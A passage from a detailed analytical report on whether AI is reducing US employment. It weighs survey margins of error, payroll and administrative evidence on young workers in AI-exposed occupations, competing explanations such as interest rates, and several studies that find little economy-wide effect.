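The published margins cover only sampling error, and they depend on people answering the survey. GAO found that the household survey's response rate fell from 87% in 2015 to 69% in 2025, while the payroll survey's fell from 62% to 42%. The response rate for the survey of vacancies and turnover fell further, from 68% in 2014 to about 33% in 2024, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

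When fewer people answer a survey, its margin of error widens. The BLS used to require that a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate be statistically significant. In April 2025 it relaxed the requirement to 0.3 points, or about 510,000 people in today's labour force. The estimates will also be biased if the people who answer differ from those who don't. The studies GAO reviewed found little such bias in the unemployment rate, but none of them covered the years after 2021.

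The margins are much wider for small groups. In October, the teenage unemployment rate had to move by 2.1 points in one month for the change to be statistically significant, ten times the requirement for the whole labour force. Age groups within a single occupation are smaller still. The household survey samples about 60,000 eligible households, and at a 69% response rate about 41,000 answer. With two people aged 16 or over in each, each respondent represents about 3,400 people. If the country had 300,000 programmers aged 22 to 25, the survey would reach about 90 of them. Chance alone would typically move that number by nine or ten, so a tenth of young programmers could lose their jobs without a clear change in the data.

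Combining several months of data helps less than one might expect, because a year's data contain many repeat answers from the same people. Interviewers contact the same household eight times over 16 months, according to BLS's *CPS Response Rates*. Research on young workers in exposed occupations therefore relies heavily on records from payroll companies.

Interviewers collected no household data for October 2025 because the federal government was shut down from 1 October to 12 November. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* says that the survey can't provide estimates for the fourth quarter. In November the response rate fell to 64.0%, the lowest on record, and the smallest statistically significant change in the unemployment rate rose to 0.26 percentage points, from 0.21 in September. The payroll survey does have an October figure, a loss of 140,000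 jobs that came entirely from government. Without household data for that month, nobody can tell how many of the people affected were looking for work, had retired or had already found another job.

The payroll figures pose a different problem because they keep changing after publication. The BLS first estimated that employers added 29,000 jobs in September 2026. A month later it raised the figure to 60,000, and a month after that cut it to 3,000. Such changes are normal, because many employers answer late. In 2024 the first estimate for each month covered about 60% of the employers surveyed, and the third about 90%.

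Once a year the BLS also checks its estimates against unemployment insurance tax records, which cover about 97% of employment. In February 2026 it lowered its estimate for March 2025 by 0.5%. That is about 800,000 of the roughly 160 million jobs on American payrolls, slightly more than the year's loss in the scenario where half of the displaced people stop looking for work. The BLS had published a preliminary estimate of the error, 0.6%, in September 2025, about six months after March. The final correction for March 2026 is due in February 2027, according to BLS (2026).

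Part of the error comes from new businesses, which the survey can't sample until they appear in the tax records. In the meantime, the BLS estimates their jobs with a model based largely on the past five years. GAO notes that this can produce larger revisions when the economy changes suddenly. AI could cause a similar error if it let new firms start with fewer employees than earlier ones did, because the model would keep adding jobs to the estimate that those firms had never created.

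Occupation surveys trade off speed and detail. The household survey records occupations every month but has too few respondents in most of them for reliable estimates. The BLS's large employer survey of occupations covers far more jobs, but it pools answers collected over three years, so the older answers make a sudden fall in one occupation look smaller.

### At what scale would displacement be impossible to miss?

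Large enough displacement would still show up in the surveys. The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of displaced workers, again assuming a three-month search. The threshold for a change over three months is 430,000 people, or 0.25 percentage points.

| People displaced each month | Extra unemployed after three months, if all search | Rise in rate (points) | Extra unemployed after three months, if half leave the labour force | Rise in rate (points) |
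|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 0.18 | 150,000 | 0.09 |
| 150,000 | 450,000 | 0.26 | 225,000 | 0.14 |
| 300,000 | 900,000 | 0.53 | 450,000 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1.76 | 1,500,000 | 0.92 |

If a million jobs disappeared each month, the surveys would leave little doubt about it. If everyone who lost a job looked for work, the first month's rise in unemployment would be nearly three times the one-month threshold, and the rate would reach about 5.8% by the third month. If the losses came through layoffs, monthly layoffs would rise from 1.6 million to 2.6 million. The payroll survey would show a loss about eight times its margin of error.

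Even at this scale, the unemployment rate could be misleading if half of the displaced people stopped looking for work. After a year, AI would have displaced 12 million people, yet the rate would be only about 5.1%, which many people would take for a mild slowdown. The disruption would be clearer in other figures, with employment down by 7.5 million and the participation rate down by more than two points.

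The calculation probably understates the effect, because it assumes that a million extra people a month could find work within three months. They would be competing for about 5.4 million monthly hires, and employers might be hiring less. If the search took six months and nobody left the labour force, unemployment would reach about 7.5%.

SIEPR cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment to 20%, which would mean about 27 million more unemployed people. If each searched for work for only three months, AI would have to displace 9 million people a month, far more than the 5.3 million who now leave or lose jobs each month for any reason. If each searched for two years, 1.1 million a month would be enough. A 20% rate is therefore plausible only if displaced people stay unemployed for a long time.

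Job losses would still take a short time to appear in the figures. Both surveys ask about the week or pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so a job lost on 16 November 2026 can first affect the figures published on 8 January 2027, more than seven weeks later. One expert GAO interviewed said that the jobs report did not fully capture the business closures of March 2020 until its May release.

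Speed therefore matters more to detection than the total number of people displaced. Twelve million displaced in one year would be unmistakable within a few months. If the same 12 million were displaced over ten years, at 100,000 a month, and each found a new job within three months, the unemployment rate would rise by 0.18 points at the start and no further. That low rate would correctly measure how many people were looking for work, but not how much work machines had taken over.

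## Is AI reducing employment among young workers in exposed occupations?

The household survey has too few respondents to follow young workers in a single occupation, so the best-known evidence comes from a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. They find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in other occupations. Economists disagree about how large this gap is outside ADP's client firms and how much of it AI caused.

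### The payroll study

The main sample consists of firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. In the November 2025 version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted 250,000 to 350,000 employees aged 22 to 25 each month. The household survey reaches only 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages.

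The paper sorts occupations into five groups using the theoretical exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. A task counts fully towards an occupation's score if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do that.

Total employment in these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%, so the authors see no widespread displacement. But young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

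The paper traces the gap to hiring. Young workers in the most exposed occupations didn't leave their firms more often than before, but firms hired fewer of them. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs, although the pay data exclude bonuses and shares.

The study also uses records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Some users hand over a whole task, which the authors treat as automation, and others work through it with the model, which is complementary use. For 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automating use, but there was no such relationship for complementary use. The authors consider this their most direct evidence that AI is involved.

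### Where 13%, 16% and 19% come from

Successive versions of the study have given three headline figures, starting with Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025).

| Headline | Version | Data up to | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | August 2025 | July 2025 | Most and least exposed fifths, adjusted for changes at each firm |
| 16% | November 2025 | September 2025 | The same |
| 19% | August 2026 | June 2026 | Two most exposed fifths and the other three, unadjusted |

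The 19% gap comes from comparing exposed employment, which is at 89% of its November 2022 level, with other employment, which is at 110%, since 89 is 19% less than 110. By this measure the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in eleven months.

The two earlier figures come from a regression, which in simplified form is

$$\log E[y_{f,q,t}] = \gamma_{q,t} + \alpha_{f,q} + \beta_{f,t}$$

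Here y is the number of workers of a given age group at firm f, in exposure group q, in month t. The term α captures the firm's usual mix of occupations, and β captures anything that changes all the firm's employment in that age group by the same proportion, such as losing a big customer. The term γ is the remaining change in each exposure group relative to the least exposed one. If a firm cuts its young programmers and young cleaners by a tenth each, γ doesn't change. But γ falls if higher interest rates lead the firm to cancel software projects and cut only young programmers, even though AI didn't cause those cuts.

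The regression results have weakened. The first version estimated a fall of 11.7 log points (about 11%) for the most exposed fifth. With newer data, better matching of job titles to occupations and the same rules about which firms to include, the estimate is 5.3 log points, which is not statistically significant. Looser rules give statistically significant falls of about 7% for the most exposed fifth and 11% for the next. The unadjusted gap widened, but the estimate that controls for more became less certain, so it would be a mistake to read the sequence 13, 16 and 19 as steadily strengthening evidence.

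### A relative decline is not a count of lost jobs

Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed occupations and 1,000 in other occupations. The first group then shrinks to 890 and the second grows to 1,100. The exposed group has 210 fewer workers than if it had grown at the same rate as the other group, but only 110 fewer than it started with, and total employment across both groups has fallen by just 10.

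Moves between the groups also count twice, because each one lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. If 50 of those people would have become programmers but took jobs as health aides instead, the numbers without the switch would have been 940 and 1,050, a gap of about 10%. The switch widens the gap to 19% without putting anyone out of work.

### Does the gap appear in national data?

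ADP's clients are larger than typical US firms and employ more people in exposed occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in the survey, a difference within the margin of error. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows faster employment growth among exposed young workers. Changes to the survey's population weights explain some of the discrepancy, but the 19% figure is clearly not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

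Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recalculated the payroll statistic using the monthly household survey. They used the same age group and again compared the two most exposed fifths of occupations with the other three. Between late 2022 and spring 2026, employment in the more exposed group fell by about 13% relative to the less exposed group, with a 95% interval from 4% to 23%. That interval includes the payroll estimate, but also a relative decline less than a quarter the size of that estimate.

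Their main measure adds a comparison with older workers:

$$R = \left(\log E^{\text{young}}_{\text{exposed}} - \log E^{\text{young}}_{\text{other}}\right) - \left(\log E^{\text{older}}_{\text{exposed}} - \log E^{\text{older}}_{\text{other}}\right)$$

E is the number of people employed, "exposed" occupations are the most exposed fifth, and the older group is aged 30 to 49. R doesn't change if demand for programmers of all ages drops by the same proportion. Between January–October 2022 and July 2025–September 2026, R fell by 0.127, or about 12%. In this survey, young employment in exposed occupations barely changed (+0.2%). R fell because young employment grew by 8% in other occupations, and because older workers' employment grew faster in exposed occupations than elsewhere.

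The result is fragile. Up to June 2025, R had fallen by only about 2%, though the survey would probably have missed any fall smaller than about 11%. The later fall also shrank to 2% and was not significant when Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, instead of adding up national employment first. Equal weighting makes a tiny occupation in Wyoming count as much as software development in California, so the national total better reflects how many people are affected. But the difference suggests that the gap does not hold across exposed occupations in general.

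Administrative records give firmer support. In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) used records that match employees to employers and show workers' industry and state but not their occupation. In the most exposed industries, hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds fell soon after ChatGPT's release, and their employment fell by 12% over ten quarters. Tucker attributes most of the employment decline to reduced hiring.

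### Are fewer young people getting in?

If employers are hiring fewer beginners in exposed occupations, fewer young people without jobs should be moving into them. Meng and Chen measured these moves by matching people's answers to the household survey from one month to the next. Young people's rate of entry rose by 1% relative to that of older workers, with a 95% interval from a 28% fall to a 31% rise. The survey contains too few such moves for this estimate to support or contradict the payroll result. Meng and Chen cite earlier studies of the same survey that did find weaker entry by people without jobs.

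Even the administrative records don't establish whether reduced hiring caused the decline. Tucker's measure of hires covers only people still employed at the end of the quarter, so it omits someone who starts a job in January and leaves in February. Using that measure, Meng and Chen find that hiring accounts for more of the relative decline than departures do. When they count every hire and departure, departures account for about four times as much as hiring, although the net change is the same.

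### What happened in earlier downturns

Meng and Chen also applied today's ranking of industries by AI exposure to the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and their aftermaths. The table shows their results, converted to percentages, for the 21 states with data throughout.

| Change in employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
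| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Young workers' relative decline in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

A relative decline of about 16% had happened twice before generative AI existed. Young workers in these industries seem to do badly whenever hiring weakens, so the pattern is not specific to AI.

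Unlike the two earlier episodes, the recent decline happened without a recession. In twelve-quarter periods outside recessions between 2004 and 2019, the same measure mostly stayed between −8% and +9%. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in both earlier episodes, whereas their employment recently rose slightly, possibly by chance.

Another check casts doubt on whether the decline is linked to exposure itself. Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure labels among industries to see how often a decline this large would appear. It almost never appeared when they shuffled labels among all industries, but it appeared about 12% of the time when they shuffled only within broad sectors. Some of the decline may therefore be common to white-collar sectors in general. Both the shuffling and the historical comparison were exploratory, because Meng and Chen designed them after seeing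 their first results.

### Interest rates and the hiring slowdown

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), by two economists at Google, argues that higher interest rates caused the decline. It analyses 238 million US job postings. Those in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Almost half of the decline that the payroll study found for young software engineers and customer service workers had occurred by June 2023, but OpenAI didn't offer a business version of ChatGPT until that August. It is hard to believe that firms across the country had reorganised work around ChatGPT before then.

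They also explain how a general hiring freeze could appear to target young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year it hires nobody and nobody leaves. The 22–25 group loses a quarter of its members, because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, while the older groups are refilled by workers ageing into them. In line with this, postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

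Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where young people depend less on being hired at 22. They also find that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers below the level needed to replace those leaving the group. But Meng and Chen's figures lend the ageing argument some support. Hiring rates in exposed industries fell relative to those in other industries, and they fell less for young workers than for older ones. These rates somewhat understate the fall in young hiring, since they divide hires by a shrinking number of young employees, but they don't suggest that firms singled out beginners.

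Both sides of the debate over interest rates cite a 2020 study by Zens and colleagues. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite it as evidence that workers in easily automated jobs suffer more when rates rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its data on individual occupations and found that AI-exposed occupations are less sensitive to rates on average. Adjusting for that sensitivity leaves their estimate for the most exposed fifth at 18 percentage points. The adjustment is a weak test because the sensitivity data predate 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries such as construction and manufacturing. Meng and Chen built their own measure of rate sensitivity, but it did not predict which industries would suffer after 2022, so they couldn't rule interest rates out either. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks explain up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025.

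In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede part of the argument about timing. After adjusting for changes at each firm, they find a significant decline only from 2024, and they accept that other factors probably caused at least some of the earlier fall. They also note that the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked. This is a good reply to the claim that interest rates explain everything, but a weaker one to the ageing argument, which holds if hiring stays low for any reason. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, names a depressed hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties in its *Class of 2026*.

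### Technology hiring and research taxes

Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped. This probably contributed to job losses among young programmers, but it doesn't explain why young people fell behind in other exposed work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a 19-point gap between the most and least exposed fifths in their main sample. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the gap, and leaving out technology firms reduces it to 17 points.

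A tax change also affected many of the same employers. From 2022, US firms could no longer deduct the full cost of research and software development in the year they spent the money. A start-up that spent all its revenue on programmers could owe tax on a profit it had not made. The authors argue that the results that exclude technology firms and computer occupations are evidence against this explanation too. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, and the gap widened over the following year, although firms may take time to resume hiring.

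### Graduates, schooling and remote work

More graduates competing for the same jobs would raise graduate unemployment. SIEPR puts the rate for recent graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. But a larger supply of graduates should make entry-level posts easier to fill, so it can't readily explain why fewer young people hold them. EPI finds that unemployment has also risen among young workers without degrees, and concludes that AI is unlikely to be driving the weak job market. That conclusion goes too far, because AI could still be reducing employment in some occupations while the whole market is weak.

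A more serious possibility is that something else has hurt educated young workers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point estimate halves to 9 points and is only marginally significant. In their larger sample of firms, it falls from 19 points to 6, which could be due to chance. Exposure and education overlap so much that graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed fifth of occupations.

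If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, adjusting for education removes part of the AI effect. If graduates were struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller, adjusted estimates are closer to the truth. The paper presents the two figures as a range, which seems right. It also finds declines in exposed occupations where few workers have degrees, so poorer university education can't be the whole explanation.

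Remote work is another possible explanation, because beginners learn less when experienced colleagues are at home. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent AI effect. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on ADP data and found that AI exposure mattered more than remote work. The disagreement seems to come from the difference in data, and nobody has resolved it.

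### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

In the payroll records, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen relative to the least exposed fifth, but from an unusual high. This relative employment rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when the pandemic closed restaurants and shops, and has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those points had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped at the 2018–19 level.

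This answers the simplest version of the objection, but two years is a short baseline, and the large swings before ChatGPT show that exposed and unexposed occupations can diverge for reasons unrelated to AI. Meng and Chen found that their household-survey result would no longer be statistically significant if unexplained divergence after 2022 were just 7% as large as the largest seen before.

### Firms that adopted AI, and other countries

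Exposure scores measure what AI could do, so a better test would compare firms that use it with firms that don't. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, whose work Meng and Chen cite, found slower junior hiring at US firms that adopted generative AI. But Meng and Chen also cite research linking adoption of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. SIEPR reports that total employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted business AI products. In a Strada Institute survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior hiring managers, 46% of employers that had at least explored AI said they increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13% said they cut it (Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026)).

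None of these comparisons isolates the effect of AI, because firms choose whether to adopt it. A growing company may buy AI tools and hire graduates for the same reason, while a struggling one may buy them to avoid hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't compare adopters with non-adopters directly because ADP withholds firms' identities. They compared states instead, and found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell most, by about 19%, where people use Claude most.

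Evidence from abroad is also mixed. Klein Teeselink found declines in exposed entry-level employment in Britain. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard matched AI adoption to detailed employment records. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that this study also found a fall in early-career employment, but that workplaces that adopted AI did not drive it. This is probably the strongest evidence against attributing employment gaps between more and less exposed occupations to AI, though Danish employers may behave differently from American ones. French data show both lower hiring and fewer terminated contracts among young workers in exposed jobs. In Sweden, researchers warn that seniority rules can make job cuts fall on young workers, whatever the reason for the cuts.

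### Detection, attribution and timeliness for young workers

The employment gap is detectable. It is large in payroll records and administrative data, but its national size is uncertain, and it is clear in the household survey only from mid-2025.

AI is a poor explanation for the decline in 2022 and 2023. It is a more plausible cause of the widening since 2024, but no study gives a reliable estimate of its share. To produce one, researchers would need to know which firms used AI before they changed their hiring, and then track vacancies, replacements and departures at those firms.

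The payroll data are more current than the administrative records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published results for June 2026 on 12 August, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), and now update the main series monthly. The administrative records available to Meng and Chen in November 2026 ended in 2025. A government could use the payroll figures to decide whether young people need help finding a first job, since that help is useful whatever the cause. Steering students away from exposed occupations would be much riskier, because those jobs could return if low hiring is the main problem.

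## Do economy-wide employment figures show the effect of AI?

The employment gap among young workers involves a small part of the labour force, and people who miss out on one kind of job may find another, so economists have also looked for AI's effect across whole economies. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 find little or none. Two other estimates suggest that AI may be holding back job growth in offices, but they differ greatly on how large the effect could be.

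### The jobs report for November 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). Forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. The difference between the reported loss and the expected gain is within the payroll survey's margin of error, as is the difference between the loss and the previous year's average gain of 67,000 a month.

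Little in the November figures looks like an effect of AI. Couriers and messengers lost 22,000 jobs, but BLS had recorded a gain of 17,000 in October. Health care added 17,000 jobs, a little over half its usual monthly gain. Unemployment is low among graduates, who do much of the work that language models can do. In October, it was 2.6% for people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 3.4% for everyone in that age group.

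Changes over a full year are more informative. The figures below come from *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), a summary of the BLS data by the financial blog Wolf Street.

| Industry | Jobs, November 2026 | Change over 12 months | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and business services | 22.59 million | +197,000 | +0.9% |
| Financial activities | 9.08 million | −103,000 | −1.1% |
| Information | 2.74 million | −109,000 | −3.8% |
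| Health care and social assistance | 24.0 million | +470,500 | +2.0% |
| Manufacturing | 12.7 million | +104,000 | +0.8% |

The first three industries contain much of the country's office work. Together they lost only 15,000 of their 34 million jobs in a year. But information, which includes software publishers, broadcasters and telecoms companies, shrank by nearly 4%. Wolf Street partly blames AI, but also says many of these workers now do similar work at workplaces with a different industry code. For example, when a programmer moves from a software publisher to a bank, information loses a job even though the work continues.

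### Is the mix of occupations changing unusually fast?

If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations whose work it does best should employ a shrinking share of workers. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) tests this with data from the monthly household survey. It compares the period since ChatGPT's release with the years after 1984, when offices were adopting computers, and the years after 1996, when they were adopting the internet.

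The measure is a dissimilarity index:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|s_{i,t} - s_{i,0}\right|$$

Here s is occupation i's share of all workers, measured at the start of the period and at a later time t. If 40 of every 100 workers are clerks and 60 are nurses, and the numbers later become 35 and 65, the index is 5%, meaning that 5 of every 100 workers would have to switch occupation to restore the original mix.

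The October 2025 edition covers the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing only about one percentage point faster than in the early internet years, and the faster change had begun before AI was common at work. The researchers also found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and changes in its employment or unemployment. Writing for Brookings, a Washington think tank, they described the labour market as broadly stable.

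One percentage point looks small on a chart but represents about 1.6 million of the 164 million people in work, so AI could have moved a very large number of people without making the recent period look exceptional. The index is also crude. Sampling error raises it even when nothing has changed, because the formula counts every difference as positive. If AI cut every occupation by the same proportion, the index would stay at zero.

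The historical comparison is also a lenient test. Computers changed office work over decades, so a similar pace in the first three years could still be followed by a very large effect. The study is good evidence against a sudden upheaval before the autumn of 2025, but its data end around the time the gap for young workers became clear in the same household survey.

### Unemployment in the most exposed occupations

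In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, examined unemployment directly. They built a measure of observed exposure from records of how people use Claude. A task adds to an occupation's score if a language model could do it and people use Claude for it at work, and automation counts for more than augmentation. Computer programmers score highest, at about 75%, while roughly 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero.

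The study then uses the household survey to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with those who have zero exposure. If AI were putting people out of work, unemployment among the most exposed workers should have risen relative to the unexposed group after late 2022. By early 2026, it had not clearly done so.

The study estimates that it could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point. For a quarter of the labour force, about 43 million people, that would be some 430,000 more unemployed. If each of them searched for three months, AI could displace up to about 140,000 people a month from these occupations before the study would be expected to detect it. The true limit is higher, because some displaced people would stop looking for work. The household survey also assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job belongs to neither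 group.

The one sign of weaker hiring was among people aged 22 to 25, whose rate of starting jobs in exposed occupations fell by 14% relative to 2022. Massenkoff and McCrory call this barely statistically significant. They point out that young people may have stayed in existing jobs or chosen other occupations, or that the survey may have recorded moves wrongly. The result could easily disappear with another year of data. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that Anthropic corrected a chart three days after publication because the labels for the two groups' job-start rates were swapped.

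Anthropic has an interest in the answer. A finding that AI has not raised unemployment could weaken the case for taxing or restricting its product, while high exposure scores make the product look capable. Anthropic also has usage data only from its own users, so a task that workers usually give to ChatGPT may look less exposed than it is. However, the unemployment figures come from a public survey, so anyone can repeat the analysis with a different exposure score. Yale's researchers, who do not sell an AI model, also found no relationship between exposure and unemployment.

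### Unemployment claims in California

Data on unemployment claims arrive faster than survey results and cover everyone who files. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) matched each new claim to an AI exposure score for the person's most recent job. The California Employment Development Department now publishes the results monthly in *AI and the Labor Market*, with breakdowns by age, education, industry and region.

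The California Center for Population Research's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* reports no statewide surge in layoffs from jobs highly exposed to AI as of May 2026, but some early signs of disruption.

A null result is more convincing when the method has detected a known case. The researchers identified six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025, and found the planned layoff dates in the advance notices that employers must file. Claims rose after those dates, and TechInformed reports that about 58% of the affected employees filed within ten weeks, after an adjustment for normal turnover. The tracker can therefore detect layoffs of this kind, but these six layoffs were too small to show in the state totals.

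A tracker that sorts unemployment claims by exposure to AI is much more sensitive to AI-driven layoffs than the headline count. Suppose California receives 170,000 new claims a month, a quarter of them from jobs highly exposed to AI, and AI leads employers to lay off another 10,000 people a month from those jobs. If 58% of those people file, there will be 5,800 more claims a month. That would raise total claims by only 3%, but claims from highly exposed jobs by 14%, an increase that should become clear within a few months.

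However, nearly 75% of unemployed people did not apply for benefits in 2022, according to BLS figures cited by Fortune (2026). The filing rate in the six layoffs was much higher because the people laid off had just lost steady jobs at large companies. Nationally, only 3.2 million of the 7.1 million people unemployed in October 2026 had lost a job or finished a temporary one. The tracker would also miss jobs that employers cut by leaving vacancies unfilled.

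### Danish workers who use chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) replaces exposure scores with a survey asking workers whether they use AI. The survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, in eleven occupations including accountants, software developers, journalists and customer support staff. The paper links their answers to Danish government records of each person's earnings and hours.

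"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) compared Danish workers in 11 occupations who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. It also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't, because an employer's policy depends less on a worker's ambition than the worker's own choice to use a chatbot does. Neither earnings nor hours changed significantly in any of the occupations, and the average effect was unlikely to exceed 1% in either direction. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time, but very little of that saving led to higher pay.

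This is the most precise of the four null results, but it concerns people who have jobs and use chatbots. It could miss losses that affect users and non-users equally. For example, if companies began writing their own press releases with ChatGPT, marketing agencies would lose business whether or not their staff used it, and the comparison would show no difference. The surveys also ended in 2024, before AI agents could take over long tasks. The fall in early-career employment that Iscenko and Curto Millet cite comes from later work in the same project.

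### The 1.5 million missing jobs

The largest estimate on the other side comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports their main finding that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs but would have 33.4 million if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

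The 1.5 million figure counts posts that the researchers say employers never hired for, not unemployed people. Many of the people who would have filled these posts presumably work elsewhere. "White-collar" here seems to refer to industries: finance and insurance, information, and professional and business services. It would therefore include a cleaner employed by a law firm but not an accountant employed by a hospital.

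The estimated shortfall depends heavily on the baseline. The 2005–19 trend is less steep because it includes the deep recession of 2008–09. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) describes an earlier calculation that used only 2010–19, when these industries added 569,000 jobs a year. By early 2026, they were already 2.3 million jobs below that trend.

These figures can be used to test other baselines. Six years of growth at 569,000 a year would have added 3.4 million jobs after 2019. The shortfall was 2.3 million, so the industries added 1.1 million. Their employment has hardly changed since early 2026, so subtracting that gain from the current level gives roughly 30.8 million jobs at the end of 2019. The 2005–19 path reaches 33.4 million, which implies growth of about 380,000 a year from that starting point.

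| Assumption about what would have happened | Expected jobs, late 2026 | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| From the end of 2019, growth in line with all US payrolls (about 5%) | 32.3 million | 0.4 million |
| No change after April 2023 | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
| The 2005–19 path, as in the report | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| From April 2023, growth at the 2005–19 pace | 34.0 million | 2.1 million |
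| From the end of 2019, growth at the 2010–19 pace | 34.7 million | 2.8 million |

The largest estimate is seven times the smallest, although actual employment is the same in every row. The last two rows are the least plausible, because one starts from a peak that followed a hiring boom and the other extends the trend from a decade in which employers could hire from the millions left unemployed by the recession. The first row accounts for slower growth in the whole workforce, which is now ageing, but it would understate AI's effect if AI were also slowing job growth elsewhere. The report's trend line also keeps rising, so its gap will widen by about 380,000 a year even if white-collar employment stays flat.

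Output data give a better reason to think that something has changed in these industries. In the past, they hired as they grew. *A Productivity Regime Shift in the White-Collar Core*, by Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, shows that their output has kept rising since 2022 while employment has stalled or fallen, so output per employee has grown faster than before. If higher interest rates had simply reduced demand for these services, output should have weakened too.

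AI is only one possible cause. Firms that hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 could expand for a while without hiring more. In Levanon's account, as Axios summarises it, companies cut excess staff in 2023, streamlined their work in 2023 and 2024, and found or expected savings from AI only in 2025 and 2026. He says his data cannot isolate AI's role. Irwin and Brown report that the missing-jobs researchers are similarly cautious.

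Job postings have the same baseline problem. Burning Glass and RAISE US found that in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average, which includes the boom. The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) from Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, put the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at 29% in September, down from 40% in July. AI did not become less capable in those two months, so other factors must be able to move the gap by at least 11 points.

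### Goldman's narrower estimate

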